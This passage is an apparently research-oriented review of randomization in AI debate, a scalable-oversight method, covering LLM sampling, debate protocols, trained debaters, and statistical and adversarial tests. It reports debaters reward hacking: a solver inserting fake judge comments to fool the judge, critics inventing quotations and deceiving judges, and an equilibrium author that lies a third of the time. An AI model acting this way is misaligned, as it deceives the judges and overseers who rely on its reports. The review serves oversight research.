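*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can randomize without a tool. Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 matched a 30/70 target about as closely as a software random number generator did. In rock-paper-scissors, a model using this method scored roughly even against ten pattern-detecting programs over 100 games each, although the programs had access to the full history and the model did not.

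When the options were equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 usually added up the string's character codes and took the remainder after division. This works because small amounts of unpredictability accumulate. Suppose the model needs a coin toss and each character's code is odd with probability 80%, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of $n$ codes is even differs from 1/2 by

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.6^{\,n},$$

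which is about 0.003 for ten characters. The opponent must not see the string, just as it must not see a secret seed. The method also requires the model to know the right probabilities and calculate accurately, and Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail to do so.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

For a choice between two single-token answers, a temperature of $\tau$ raises the odds to the power $1/\tau$. A higher temperature therefore moves the odds toward one to one, whatever the right mix is, and never changes which answer is more likely. Foster found that when Gemma 4 played Column without reasoning at $k = 8$, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its rate of choosing Left from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium rate of 12.5%.

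When Foster prescribed unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any temperature if it answered immediately. Raising the temperature reduced Qwen3.8's average error from 17.6 points to about 9, but raising it further eventually produced invalid replies. At a temperature of 1.5, about 15% of Qwen3.8's answers in the game were unusable.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that for some targets, GPT-4o's odds in favor of its preferred answer exceeded $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest the software allowed, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. Reaching a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

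Yang and Zhang also found that raising the temperature to its maximum had essentially no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model reasons before answering, a higher temperature varies the wording of the reasoning, but different wordings can still lead to the same answer.

### How training narrows the choices

Much of the failure appears after pretraining, when developers train models to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between a model's choices and the target probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Averaged over five targets, it was larger after instruction training in all three model families they compared.

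| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

They then tested OLMo 2 at successive stages of training, which its developers had published. The distance rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code sampled slightly better than the original, so more training does not always make sampling worse.

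GPT-4o described distributions much more accurately than it sampled from them, with an average error of 0.03 when it described a distribution in a single reply and 0.52 when it had to sample one answer per call. Telling it to follow a sampling algorithm step by step barely helped, because the "random" number it started from was predictable. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Misaki and Akiba probably had more success with the same model because their method combines many characters instead of relying on a single number.

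West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how this narrowing affects play in games. The opponent used the model's move probabilities to counter its most likely move. In rock-paper-scissors, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a loss rate 15 percentage points above its win rate before instruction training and 50 points above it after Meta's standard training. In a hiding game with seven places, the model went from a win rate 51 points above its loss rate to one 38 points below it. Hiding uniformly at random would have put the win rate 71 points above the loss rate, so the model did not play optimally even before the training.

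Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs because of how it scores them. If each answer $a$ earns a fixed reward $r(a)$ and the policy gives it with probability $x_a$, the average reward is $\sum_a x_a r(a)$, which is maximized by putting all the probability on the best answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a training run for a search agent in which policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that found that performance rises predictably as entropy falls.

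The fall in entropy is not inevitable. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which entropy was collapsing until fixing numerical problems in the software made it rise rapidly. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers for matching a stated distribution, but did not test this.

In self-play, unlike this kind of training, the opponent adapts, which changes the reward for each action. A debater that keeps choosing the same line can start losing and learn to vary its choice. But it learns only from the actions it samples. A model that starts out nearly deterministic might try another line only about once in a million debates, so it may never discover that the other line would do better.

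### From two letters to long arguments

Foster's prompts listed two actions and the exact payoff of every outcome. A debater, by contrast, has to recognize which of its possible arguments are strategically different and estimate how well each would work. Yang and Zhang found that even presenting a two-action game as a simple business story could make this harder. In the story, a startup chose between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tried to match its choice. The startup would earn $10 million if it alone chose luxury and $15 million if it alone chose affordable.

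The optimal strategy is to choose luxury 60% of the time, by the same calculation as in the two-line game. The models considered this solution less often than in the plainly worded game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, settled on luxury after trying to guess what the rival would guess.

Long arguments might also contain more useful randomness than one-letter answers. A model that averages 0.07 nats of entropy per token, or about 0.1 bits, still generates roughly 26 bits of entropy over 260 tokens. Small differences early in an argument could lead the model to dispute different claims later. The two-letter experiments cannot show whether this happens, or whether the wording varies while the model keeps disputing the same claim.

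A one-time choice also cannot show whether a model adjusts its probabilities correctly as a debate proceeds. Foster gave the models no particular incentive to win, because they were not paid and the prompt did not tell them to maximize their earnings. Developers train debaters on wins and losses, which could teach a model to randomize where these models did not.

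## What AI debate protocols hide and how debaters have been trained

Whether a debater needs to randomize depends on what it cannot see when it moves. The table sorts the main debate protocols by what they hide from debaters. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, acts as the referee.

| Protocol | What is hidden | Who has to mix, in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating open turns | Nothing, though a debater may not understand all it reads | Nobody with unlimited ability, but a limited critic often does |
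| Simultaneous turns | The statement the opponent is writing | Usually both debaters |
| Cross-examination of a separate copy | Each copy's questions and answers, from the other copy | The questioner |
| Private questions from the judge | The opponent's questions and answers | No honest debater, if every question has one correct answer |
| Prover–estimator debate | No moves, though neither side may know which claim is false | Neither honest debater |

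### Open turns and limited debaters

Debaters with unlimited ability never need to randomize when they take turns and can see every move. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network. Each program searched ahead and played the move it had explored most, so its play was nearly deterministic. The judge identified 59.4% of the images from six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of the debates in which the programs chose the six pixels.

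Language models cannot search a debate this thoroughly. A critic may read every line of an argument and still not know which one is false. If the author knows, the critic is in the same position as the honest prover in the three-line game.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a protocol in which one debater, the author, supports a claim with subclaims and says which of them are true. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns those answers into a conclusion. The other debater, the critic, then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or picks one subclaim to debate next.

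Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support a method, and the author says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the author has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A critic that draws one of the 66 at random finds a misdescribed paper with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If the author can predict the critic's choice, it can ensure that the critic picks a paper it described truthfully and finds nothing wrong.

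For other rules, Li and colleagues obtain the right probabilities from a linear program. Call a set $B$ of the author's answers critical if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Give each answer $i$ a weight $c_i \ge 0$, and solve

$$\rho = \min \sum_i c_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} c_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every critical set } B.$$

The critic picks answer $i$ with probability $c_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is false, the author's wrong answers form a critical set, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. When a conclusion depends on three lines all being true, each line is critical by itself, so $\rho = 3$. If only one line is false, the critic picks it a third of the time.

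The chance that a debate follows a falsehood through all $d$ rounds is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, this lower bound is 1/64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a dishonest author with 95% probability. If each step has 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take nearly a million checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgments only by querying them can do fundamentally better.

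The critic has to mix here because the author may know where the falsehood is. When neither side knows, randomizing may not help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an author who claims that a product of two huge primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false without revealing a factor. The author divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains one. If neither debater has reason to think the factor is more likely to be in one interval than another, the shared-ignorance argument applies, and a fixed choice of interval does as well as a random one. But both choices are likely to miss the factor, and the problem gets worse with every round. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

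### Simultaneous turns

In the digit experiment, the honest program won 87.4% of debates when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. Irving and colleagues suggested that simultaneous statements could remove advantages from move order, but warned that they might make the game noisier or harder to learn. They also proposed playing each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap as in Go.

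Suppose a dishonest debater has two misleading arguments, and the honest debater has room to rebut only one of them. The honest debater wins 90% of the time if it rebuts the argument its opponent uses and 50% if it rebuts the other.

| How the honest debater chooses its rebuttal | Winning probability it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Always the same rebuttal, simultaneous turns | 50% |
| A fair coin toss, simultaneous turns | 70% |
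| After reading the opponent's argument | 90% |

With simultaneous turns, this debater therefore loses 20 percentage points even if it randomizes correctly, and another 20 if it doesn't. In a debate with several rounds, each debater can answer earlier statements in the next round, so the problem is worst in the last one. A rule against new arguments in the last round would remove much of the guessing.

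Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, illustrates how much a predictable player can lose. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) notes that an opponent who knows a player's pure strategy is essentially playing ordinary chess, because they can work out every hidden move. The paper describes an early position in which White gains almost a pawn on average by mixing queen and knight moves. Its program, Obscuro, therefore keeps some randomness in its final choice of move.

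### Cross-examination and private questions

In cross-examination, a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the exchange. This makes it harder for the opponent to adjust its claims to suit each new question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar check in the last round of their protocol, where a fresh copy of the prover supplies the evidence without any context from the debate.

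In the three-coloring example from earlier, the questioner has to mix. Suppose there are four points, each joined to all the others, so that no correct coloring with three colors exists. The questioner asks one copy for the color of one point and another copy for the color of a second point, which may be the same one. If the questioner always uses the same pair, the dishonest copies can prepare two acceptable answers and never lose. If it draws one of the 16 ordered pairs at random, any plan the copies could agree on fails for at least two of the pairs, so the questioner wins with probability at least 1/8.

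Independent randomness, however, can hurt honest copies. If a graph has several correct colorings and each copy picks one at random, their answers may contradict each other. The copies need to follow the same fixed coloring, or choose one with a shared seed that the questioner cannot see.

Private questions from the judge can also require debaters to use mixed strategies, but the judge can often supply the randomness instead. In Kol and Raz's circuit protocol, for example, honest debaters lose very little by answering deterministically.

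A protocol can also hide evidence. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), only the prover has the witness, the information that establishes its answer. In the earlier doubly-efficient protocol, the prover announces the witness at the start. The paper proves that if the honest opponent is efficient, the debate reduces to a single-prover protocol, so an impossibility result for single provers also limits how well a debate can keep the witness hidden.

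### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability distribution over which of them are true. A trusted source of randomness draws a set of answers from that distribution. The protocol rewards the prover for predicting the direction of inconsistencies between the estimator's successive estimates. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round, and in the last round human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

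The estimator does not have to randomize, because it states its uncertainty openly and the protocol makes the random draw. But it must be well calibrated. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. If the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, the prover has nothing to gain on average. If it guesses instead, giving one subclaim a probability of 0 and the rest a probability of 1, the prover can easily exploit it by saying that the estimate of 0 is too low. If the judge checks that subclaim next, the prover earns an average of 0.9 points, before the protocol scales the rewards.

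Jang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that language models may find this easier than mixing. But judging which parts of an argument are doubtful is harder than repeating probabilities from a prompt.

An honest prover doesn't have to randomize either. It answers truthfully and picks the subclaim where the estimate is furthest from the truth. The theorem guarantees this prover a positive average reward against any estimator if it knows the answers and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. Against a dishonest prover, the theorem constructs a good estimator only after fixing the prover's strategy, so it does not show that a single estimator can do well against all provers. Li and colleagues' random critic does well against all of them for the same class of problems. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how the original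 theorem defined stability.

### Choosing an argument and choosing to be honest

In all the examples so far, an honest debater randomizes over which true argument to make or which claim to challenge. But Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. A debater could then randomize over whether to tell the truth.

A small game shows how this can happen. An author gives a true or a false answer, and a critic with limited time decides how to attack it before knowing which it is. The critic can either search for a real error or nitpick, and nitpicking makes even a careful solution look doubtful. The table gives the author's chance of winning.

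| | Critic searches for an error | Critic nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In equilibrium, the author tells the truth only two-thirds of the time, so a developer who trained it to perfect equilibrium play would get a model that lies in a third of its answers. The critic searches for errors 2/9 of the time, and the author wins with probability 2/3. An author that always told the truth could guarantee a win probability of only 0.6, so complete honesty has an exploitability of 0.067.

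The author has an incentive to lie because the judge is too easily swayed by nitpicking. If the judge resisted nitpicking well enough to raise the 0.6 to 0.85, a true answer would do better than a false one against both attacks, and the author's best strategy would be to tell the truth every time. A critic that could recognize a false answer before choosing its attack would also remove the incentive to lie, because false answers would then get only 0.2.

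Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. This game also produces that cycle. In the table, the critic does better by nitpicking when the author is truthful, the author does better by lying when the critic nitpicks, and the critic does better by searching when the author lies.

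They suggested training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training, which sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. A pool can stabilize training without making the debaters honest. Even if it worked perfectly in this game, the author would end up lying a third of the time.

### Debate as regret minimization

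*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen et al., 2023) studies how debaters could reach an equilibrium when choosing among an enormous number of texts. Regret matching keeps a separate total for every action, which is impossible with $2^{1000}$ possible texts. Chen and colleagues instead assume that a debater can call an oracle, a procedure that instantly finds the best text given the opponent's past moves.

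Even this is not enough in general. If the oracle returns only the exact best reply, earlier work implies that no efficient algorithm can avoid regret that grows with the square root of the number of texts $N$. The method that works, called follow the perturbed leader, adds a random amount $r(a)$ to each text's score before choosing the best:

$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \Big[\sum_{s=1}^{t} u_s(a) + r(a)\Big].$$

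Here $u_s(a)$ is what text $a$ would have earned in round $s$. The noise makes the debater's choice hard to predict. Expected regret after $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For texts of 1,000 bits, $\ln N$ is about 693, so reducing average regret to 0.05 takes roughly 277,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

The result requires much more than ordinary self-play provides. The oracle must find the best of all possible texts after adding the noise, while a trained language model finds only a reasonably good one. The payoffs must stay the same from round to round, and both debaters must keep their regret low. Even then, only the average of their play is guaranteed to converge.

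In a coarse correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to one fixed action for the whole game. Chen and colleagues write that in zero-sum games every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but this is only guaranteed if the players choose independently, each from their own average strategy. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always make the same sign, using each sign a third of the time. Neither gains by switching to a fixed sign, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium because their choices are not independent. Debaters that use the average strategies therefore have to draw from them separately.

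Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in practice, using GPT-3.5 for the debaters and the judge. The debaters argued opposite answers to 100 reading-comprehension questions for up to five rounds. In the control runs, they always chose the most likely output. In other runs, they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, saw the judge's scores with noise added, or did both. All three changes increased the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination's increase was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$, one-tailed).

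This is weak evidence for randomizing. With three comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance. The experiment also did not train the debaters or let an opponent study them, so the improvement may have come from more varied arguments rather than from the debaters being harder to exploit.

### Experiments that trained debaters

The largest detailed experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve math problems and to criticize solutions. The critic replied to the finished solution, and then a weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. Both roles used the same weights, but each player's private reasoning was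 hidden from the other player and the judge.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

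The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when its instructions told it to confirm them, because its reward depended only on the judge rejecting the answer. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Without word limits, it overwhelmed the judge with long critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain subtle errors.

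To see whether the players were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched each saved version against slightly earlier and later opponents. Win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycling. This makes a fast cycle unlikely, because in a cycle each new version would keep beating the opponent from a little earlier. But a new opponent could still beat one of the players even after they stop improving against each other. Kenton and colleagues did not train an opponent from scratch against the finished debater, and they do not report a sampling temperature.

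Kenton and colleagues also describe two recent projects with mixed results. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly deceived the judge. Gould and colleagues, who simulated training by choosing the best of many samples, found that a critic helped but optimizing it added little.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained prover–estimator debaters on reading-comprehension questions. Their main runs used models with 1 billion parameters, and others used 3 and 8 billion. They updated the estimator every iteration to match truth labels from a stronger model, and the prover every five iterations. The estimator's calibration did not improve reliably, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover stayed close to its original policy.

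Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. Their results don't rule out simpler explanations, such as small models, shallow debates, and prover subclaims that often had little to do with the original claim. Because the prover barely changed, the results also can't show whether self-play would find an equilibrium.

In an earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used simultaneous turns, the setting where theory most clearly calls for mixing. They trained debaters on two-answer reading questions and assigned each debater a side. Judge accuracy rose by about four percentage points. They measured debating skill in matches against other versions of the model, so the results don't show how an opponent trained to beat the model would do.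 The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes earlier work that also trained debaters by self-play, but without a significant gain in judge accuracy.

### Comparing the remedies

A deterministic debater can be exploited only if it faces an opponent. Irving and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model with debate and then deploy it to answer questions without debating. Such a model can always give its most likely answer, because there is no opponent to exploit it. The remedies therefore matter during training, and after deployment only if the debates continue.

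As one remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed giving each debater its opponent's activations, the internal values the opponent's network computed on earlier turns. They argued that this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. It would also bring the game closer to perfect information.

But sharing too much can hurt the honest side. If, before the author writes the lines, a critic's activations reveal which one it plans to check, the author can put the falsehood in a different line. In the three-line game, this lowers the honest prover's chance of winning from 2/3 to 0. A critic that picks a line at random after reading the argument has no plan to leak. Sharing is therefore safest for arguments that a debater has already made and can no longer change.

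The judge can also randomize, which works best when the right probabilities follow from public information. In Li and colleagues' protocol, those probabilities depend only on the agreed rule and the author's answers, so the judge could draw the subclaim itself. In the example with 99 papers, this would raise a predictable critic's chance of success from 0 to at least 26%. If only the critic knows which claims are suspicious, the judge can draw from the critic's list, as in the earlier million-line example.

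A debater given a secret seed or a random-number tool must still choose the probabilities, and the models Foster tested often failed to find the right mix even with such a tool. Foster also notes that when many people use the same model, opponents get more chances to learn the patterns in its play. A seed is most useful when the developer already knows the right mix, or when the debater has been trained to make different choices with different seeds.

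If one policy is drawn at random from a pool before each debate, no single model has to randomize. The pool must contain policies that differ in relevant ways, in the right proportions. In the three-line game, three policies that each leave out a different line are enough for optimal play. But if seven of ten policies leave out line 3, a dishonest author can put the falsehood there and hold the honest prover to 30%.

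Successive versions from one training run may well share such a habit. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses quality-diversity evolution, a search method that keeps strong strategies of many kinds. The paper compares debaters by their average win rate after swapping sides, which measures how often each one persuades the judge. To choose a pool that is hard to exploit, a developer would also need each policy's results against every kind of opponent, because the best mix may give a lot of weight to a policy with a mediocre average.

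## Statistical and adversarial tests for equilibrium play

Randomizing with a seed, a tool or a pool of policies protects a debater only if the resulting play is close to an equilibrium, and developers can't establish this from the results they usually look at. A single transcript shows one choice at each decision, which is as consistent with a fixed plan as with any mix that includes that choice. Self-play win rates don't help either, because if two copies of a debater argue and then swap sides, each wins half the debates on average, however badly they play.

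A good score against an equilibrium opponent is also weak evidence of equilibrium play, as in matching pennies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock breaks even on average against an opponent who shows each sign a third of the time, but loses every game to one who always shows paper. An equilibrium opponent does expose outright blunders. If the game had a fourth sign that lost to the other three, a player who used it would lose on average to an opponent who mixed those three equally.

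Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, show how misleading a direct match can be. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a game small enough to compute exact best responses. A near-equilibrium program won 0.72 chips per game from this agent. A best-responding opponent would have won about 2.4, slightly more than it would win from a player who chose every action at random.

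### Three tests from studies of people

Economists test whether people play an equilibrium by checking three of its consequences. Each player uses each action with its equilibrium frequency. When the game is repeated, each choice is independent of earlier ones, so past play doesn't help an opponent predict the next one. All the actions a player uses succeed equally often against an equilibrium opponent, because otherwise the player would drop the weaker ones.

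Equal success rates are easy to misread, as tennis shows. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) models a serve as a simultaneous choice in which the server aims left or right while the receiver guesses a side to favor. The table gives the server's chance of winning the point.

| | Receiver favors left | Receiver favors right |
|---|---|---|
| Server aims left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Server aims right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

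In equilibrium, the receiver favors left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points on either side. If the receiver favored left only half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right. Comparing the server's success rates on the two sides therefore tests whether the receiver is mixing correctly. It doesn't test whether the server is, because the server could aim left every time against an equilibrium receiver and still win 65%. A developer testing a debater this way has to compare the success rates of its opponent's different moves.

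Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment is the classic laboratory test. Each player picks a joker or one of three number cards (ace, two or three). The first player wins if both pick jokers or if they pick different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both players pick the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got a nickel.

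As a group, O'Neill's subjects picked the joker in 39.4% of their choices, almost exactly the equilibrium rate, but individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined the data and found less support for equilibrium play than O'Neill had. Players' choices depended strongly on their own previous choices, and several players also reacted to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal conclude that the players did not expect equilibrium play from their opponents, and they did not find that experience brought any player closer to it.

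Walker and Wooders applied two tests to O'Neill's data and to tennis. One compares success rates, and the other checks independence by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same choice. A player who played 52 jokers and 53 other cards in random order would produce about 53.5 runs on average. One of O'Neill's subjects had those totals but produced 79 runs, a sign that the subject switched far too often.

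The tennis data came from ten long matches between top male players, with 3,026 first serves. Each match has four separate situations, depending on who serves and from which side of the court. Across all 40 situations combined, the win rates fit equilibrium play well. The order of the serves did not, because even these players switched between left and right too often. Walker and Wooders calculated that their test had a 58% chance of detecting a departure from equilibrium if receivers had chosen left 50% of the time instead of two-thirds, and a 98% chance if they had chosen left 40% of the time.

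Penalty kicks in soccer are closer to the theory, because the kicker and goalkeeper must choose a side at almost the same time and the outcome is immediate. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) collected 459 kicks from three years of the French and Italian leagues. Most kickers took only a few, and rarely against the same goalkeeper twice, so the economists identified predictions that hold even when the data combine players of different abilities. One is that kickers should choose the center more often than goalkeepers do. The data supported this prediction, as Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) report in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*. There was weak evidence against equal scoring rates among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks.

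*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) uses data on 1,417 penalty kicks, enough to test 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually. Kickers scored about 94% of the time when the goalkeeper went the wrong way. When the goalkeeper guessed correctly, they scored 70% of the time on their stronger side and 58% on their weaker side. These rates imply that, in equilibrium, kickers should choose their stronger side 61.5% of the time and goalkeepers should go there 58.0% of the time. The actual rates were 60.0% and 57.7%.

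The table shows how many individual tests in the three data sets rejected equilibrium play at the 5% level. At that level, each test has about a 5% chance of rejecting equilibrium play when the players are following it.

| Data | Players or situations tested | Rejections expected by chance | Unequal success rates | Choices not independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's card game | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 |
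| Tennis serves | 40 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty kicks | 42 | 2.1 | 3 | 2 |

Palacios-Huerta's players are the only ones who pass both tests, but each of them took part in only 30 to 50 kicks, so a test of one player could easily miss a moderate bias. Gauriot and colleagues also object that the analysis treats kicks against different goalkeepers as the same game.

### What larger samples changed

Larger datasets can show small departures from equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues used ball-tracking records of 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional tennis matches. Men's win rates fit equilibrium closely. Women's win rates fit less well, but the misfit came from matches with lower-ranked receivers. Win rates against top-ranked women were consistent with equilibrium.

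Both men and women switched serve direction too often for their serves to be independent. After a serve to the right, a player who was otherwise equally likely to serve to either side would serve right again 42% of the time if male and 34% if female. Higher-ranked men did this less, but among women rank made no difference.

A habit can be statistically obvious and still barely reduce the share of points a player can guarantee. In the example game above, a server who tosses a fair coin can guarantee 64% of points. One who switches sides 58% of the time can still guarantee about 63% against a receiver who fully exploits the habit. A developer therefore needs to know how much a departure from equilibrium lowers that share, as well as whether the departure exists.

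Gauriot and colleagues found that large samples can also make the test unreliable. Walker and Wooders' method relies on an approximation that is slightly wrong when a situation contains few serves, and these small errors add up over thousands of situations. In simulations with 7,000 situations of 30 serves each, the method rejected equilibrium every time, although the simulated receivers were playing it perfectly. A replacement test based on exact probabilities rejected it in 4.7% of simulations, as it should. The new test also detected, in 85% of simulations, receivers who chose left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. Testing a debater on thousands of questions with a few runs each raises the same problem.

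Evidence from other sports fits the theory less well. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often. A rough calculation suggests that fixing these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

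Equilibrium play may not depend on professional status. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) had junior soccer players take repeated penalties against the same opponents and found results consistent with equilibrium. It's unclear whether the skill carries over to other games. A 2008 study reported that professional soccer players also play the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but Gauriot and colleagues note that a later team could not replicate this and that Wooders disputes the original analysis.

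### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

A statistical test finds only the kinds of patterns the tester thought to look for, whereas an adversarial test leaves the search to a learning algorithm. The tester freezes the policy, trains an opponent against it and measures how much the opponent gains. Because the policy no longer adapts, the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem with a fixed best answer.

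To interpret the gain, the tester has to compare it with the game's value. A debater that defends a wrong answer is supposed to lose, so a heavy defeat in that role proves nothing by itself. Timbers and colleagues use a measure that avoids the problem by testing both roles. Let $x$ be the policy's strategy as first player and $y$ its strategy as second player. Its exploitabilities in the two roles add up to

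$$\big[v-\min_b W(x,b)\big]+\big[\max_a W(a,y)-v\big]=\max_a W(a,y)-\min_b W(x,b),$$

and the value $v$ cancels. Suppose one trained attacker holds the debater to 40% in the first role, and another beats it 65% of the time in the second role of the same game. The two exploitabilities then add up to at least 25 percentage points, even if nobody knows the value. The true total may be higher, because better attackers might exist.

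The attacker is allowed to know the frozen policy but not its current random draws. Timbers and colleagues enforced this in their method, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. At each step of the search, the attacker samples the hidden information from the probabilities implied by the policy and what it has seen. An attacker that saw the real cards would win more than any legitimate opponent could, and the test would overstate the policy's weakness.

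The table compares how much of the known exploitability this trained attacker and an older one found in two very simple strategies for two-player Texas hold'em with a restricted set of bets. The older attacker uses a shallow search and hand-written poker rules.

| Frozen strategy | Trained attacker | Hand-written attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Chooses at random | 99% | 65% |

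Each attacker missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely. The strategies they attacked are among the crudest in poker, so a failed attack on a sophisticated policy is very little evidence of how exploitable that policy is.

Timbers and colleagues also recommend recording how much training an attacker needs. In chess, a strong program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, but the first is much harder to beat. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, the self-taught program for chess and Go, and their method learned to exploit it.

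*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this kind of search as computationally prohibitive in games where the hidden information could take very many forms. A debater's unseen message could be almost any text, so an attacker would probably have to learn from complete debates instead.

### Attacks on Go programs

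The best-known adversarial tests involve KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained opponents against frozen copies of it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), these opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateurs can easily beat the opponents.

The main attack leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures before KataGo responds to the threat. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without computer help.

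Both players in Go see the whole board, so perfect play never requires randomness. KataGo lost because it misjudged certain positions, and randomizing its moves would not have corrected those misjudgments. Similarly, a successful attack on a debater would not show whether the debater randomizes with the wrong probabilities or makes poor arguments. To find out, a developer could replace the debater's choice at the suspect decision with a draw from better probabilities and then train a new attacker. If the attacker's gain disappears, the problem was the debater's predictability.

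KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly adapted attacker then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024, and another attacker won 56% of games against the May version at 65,536 simulations. Both attackers still relied on ring-shaped groups. The extra training had made the weakness harder to exploit but had not removed it, so a program's resistance to known attackers is a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

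### Testing a debater

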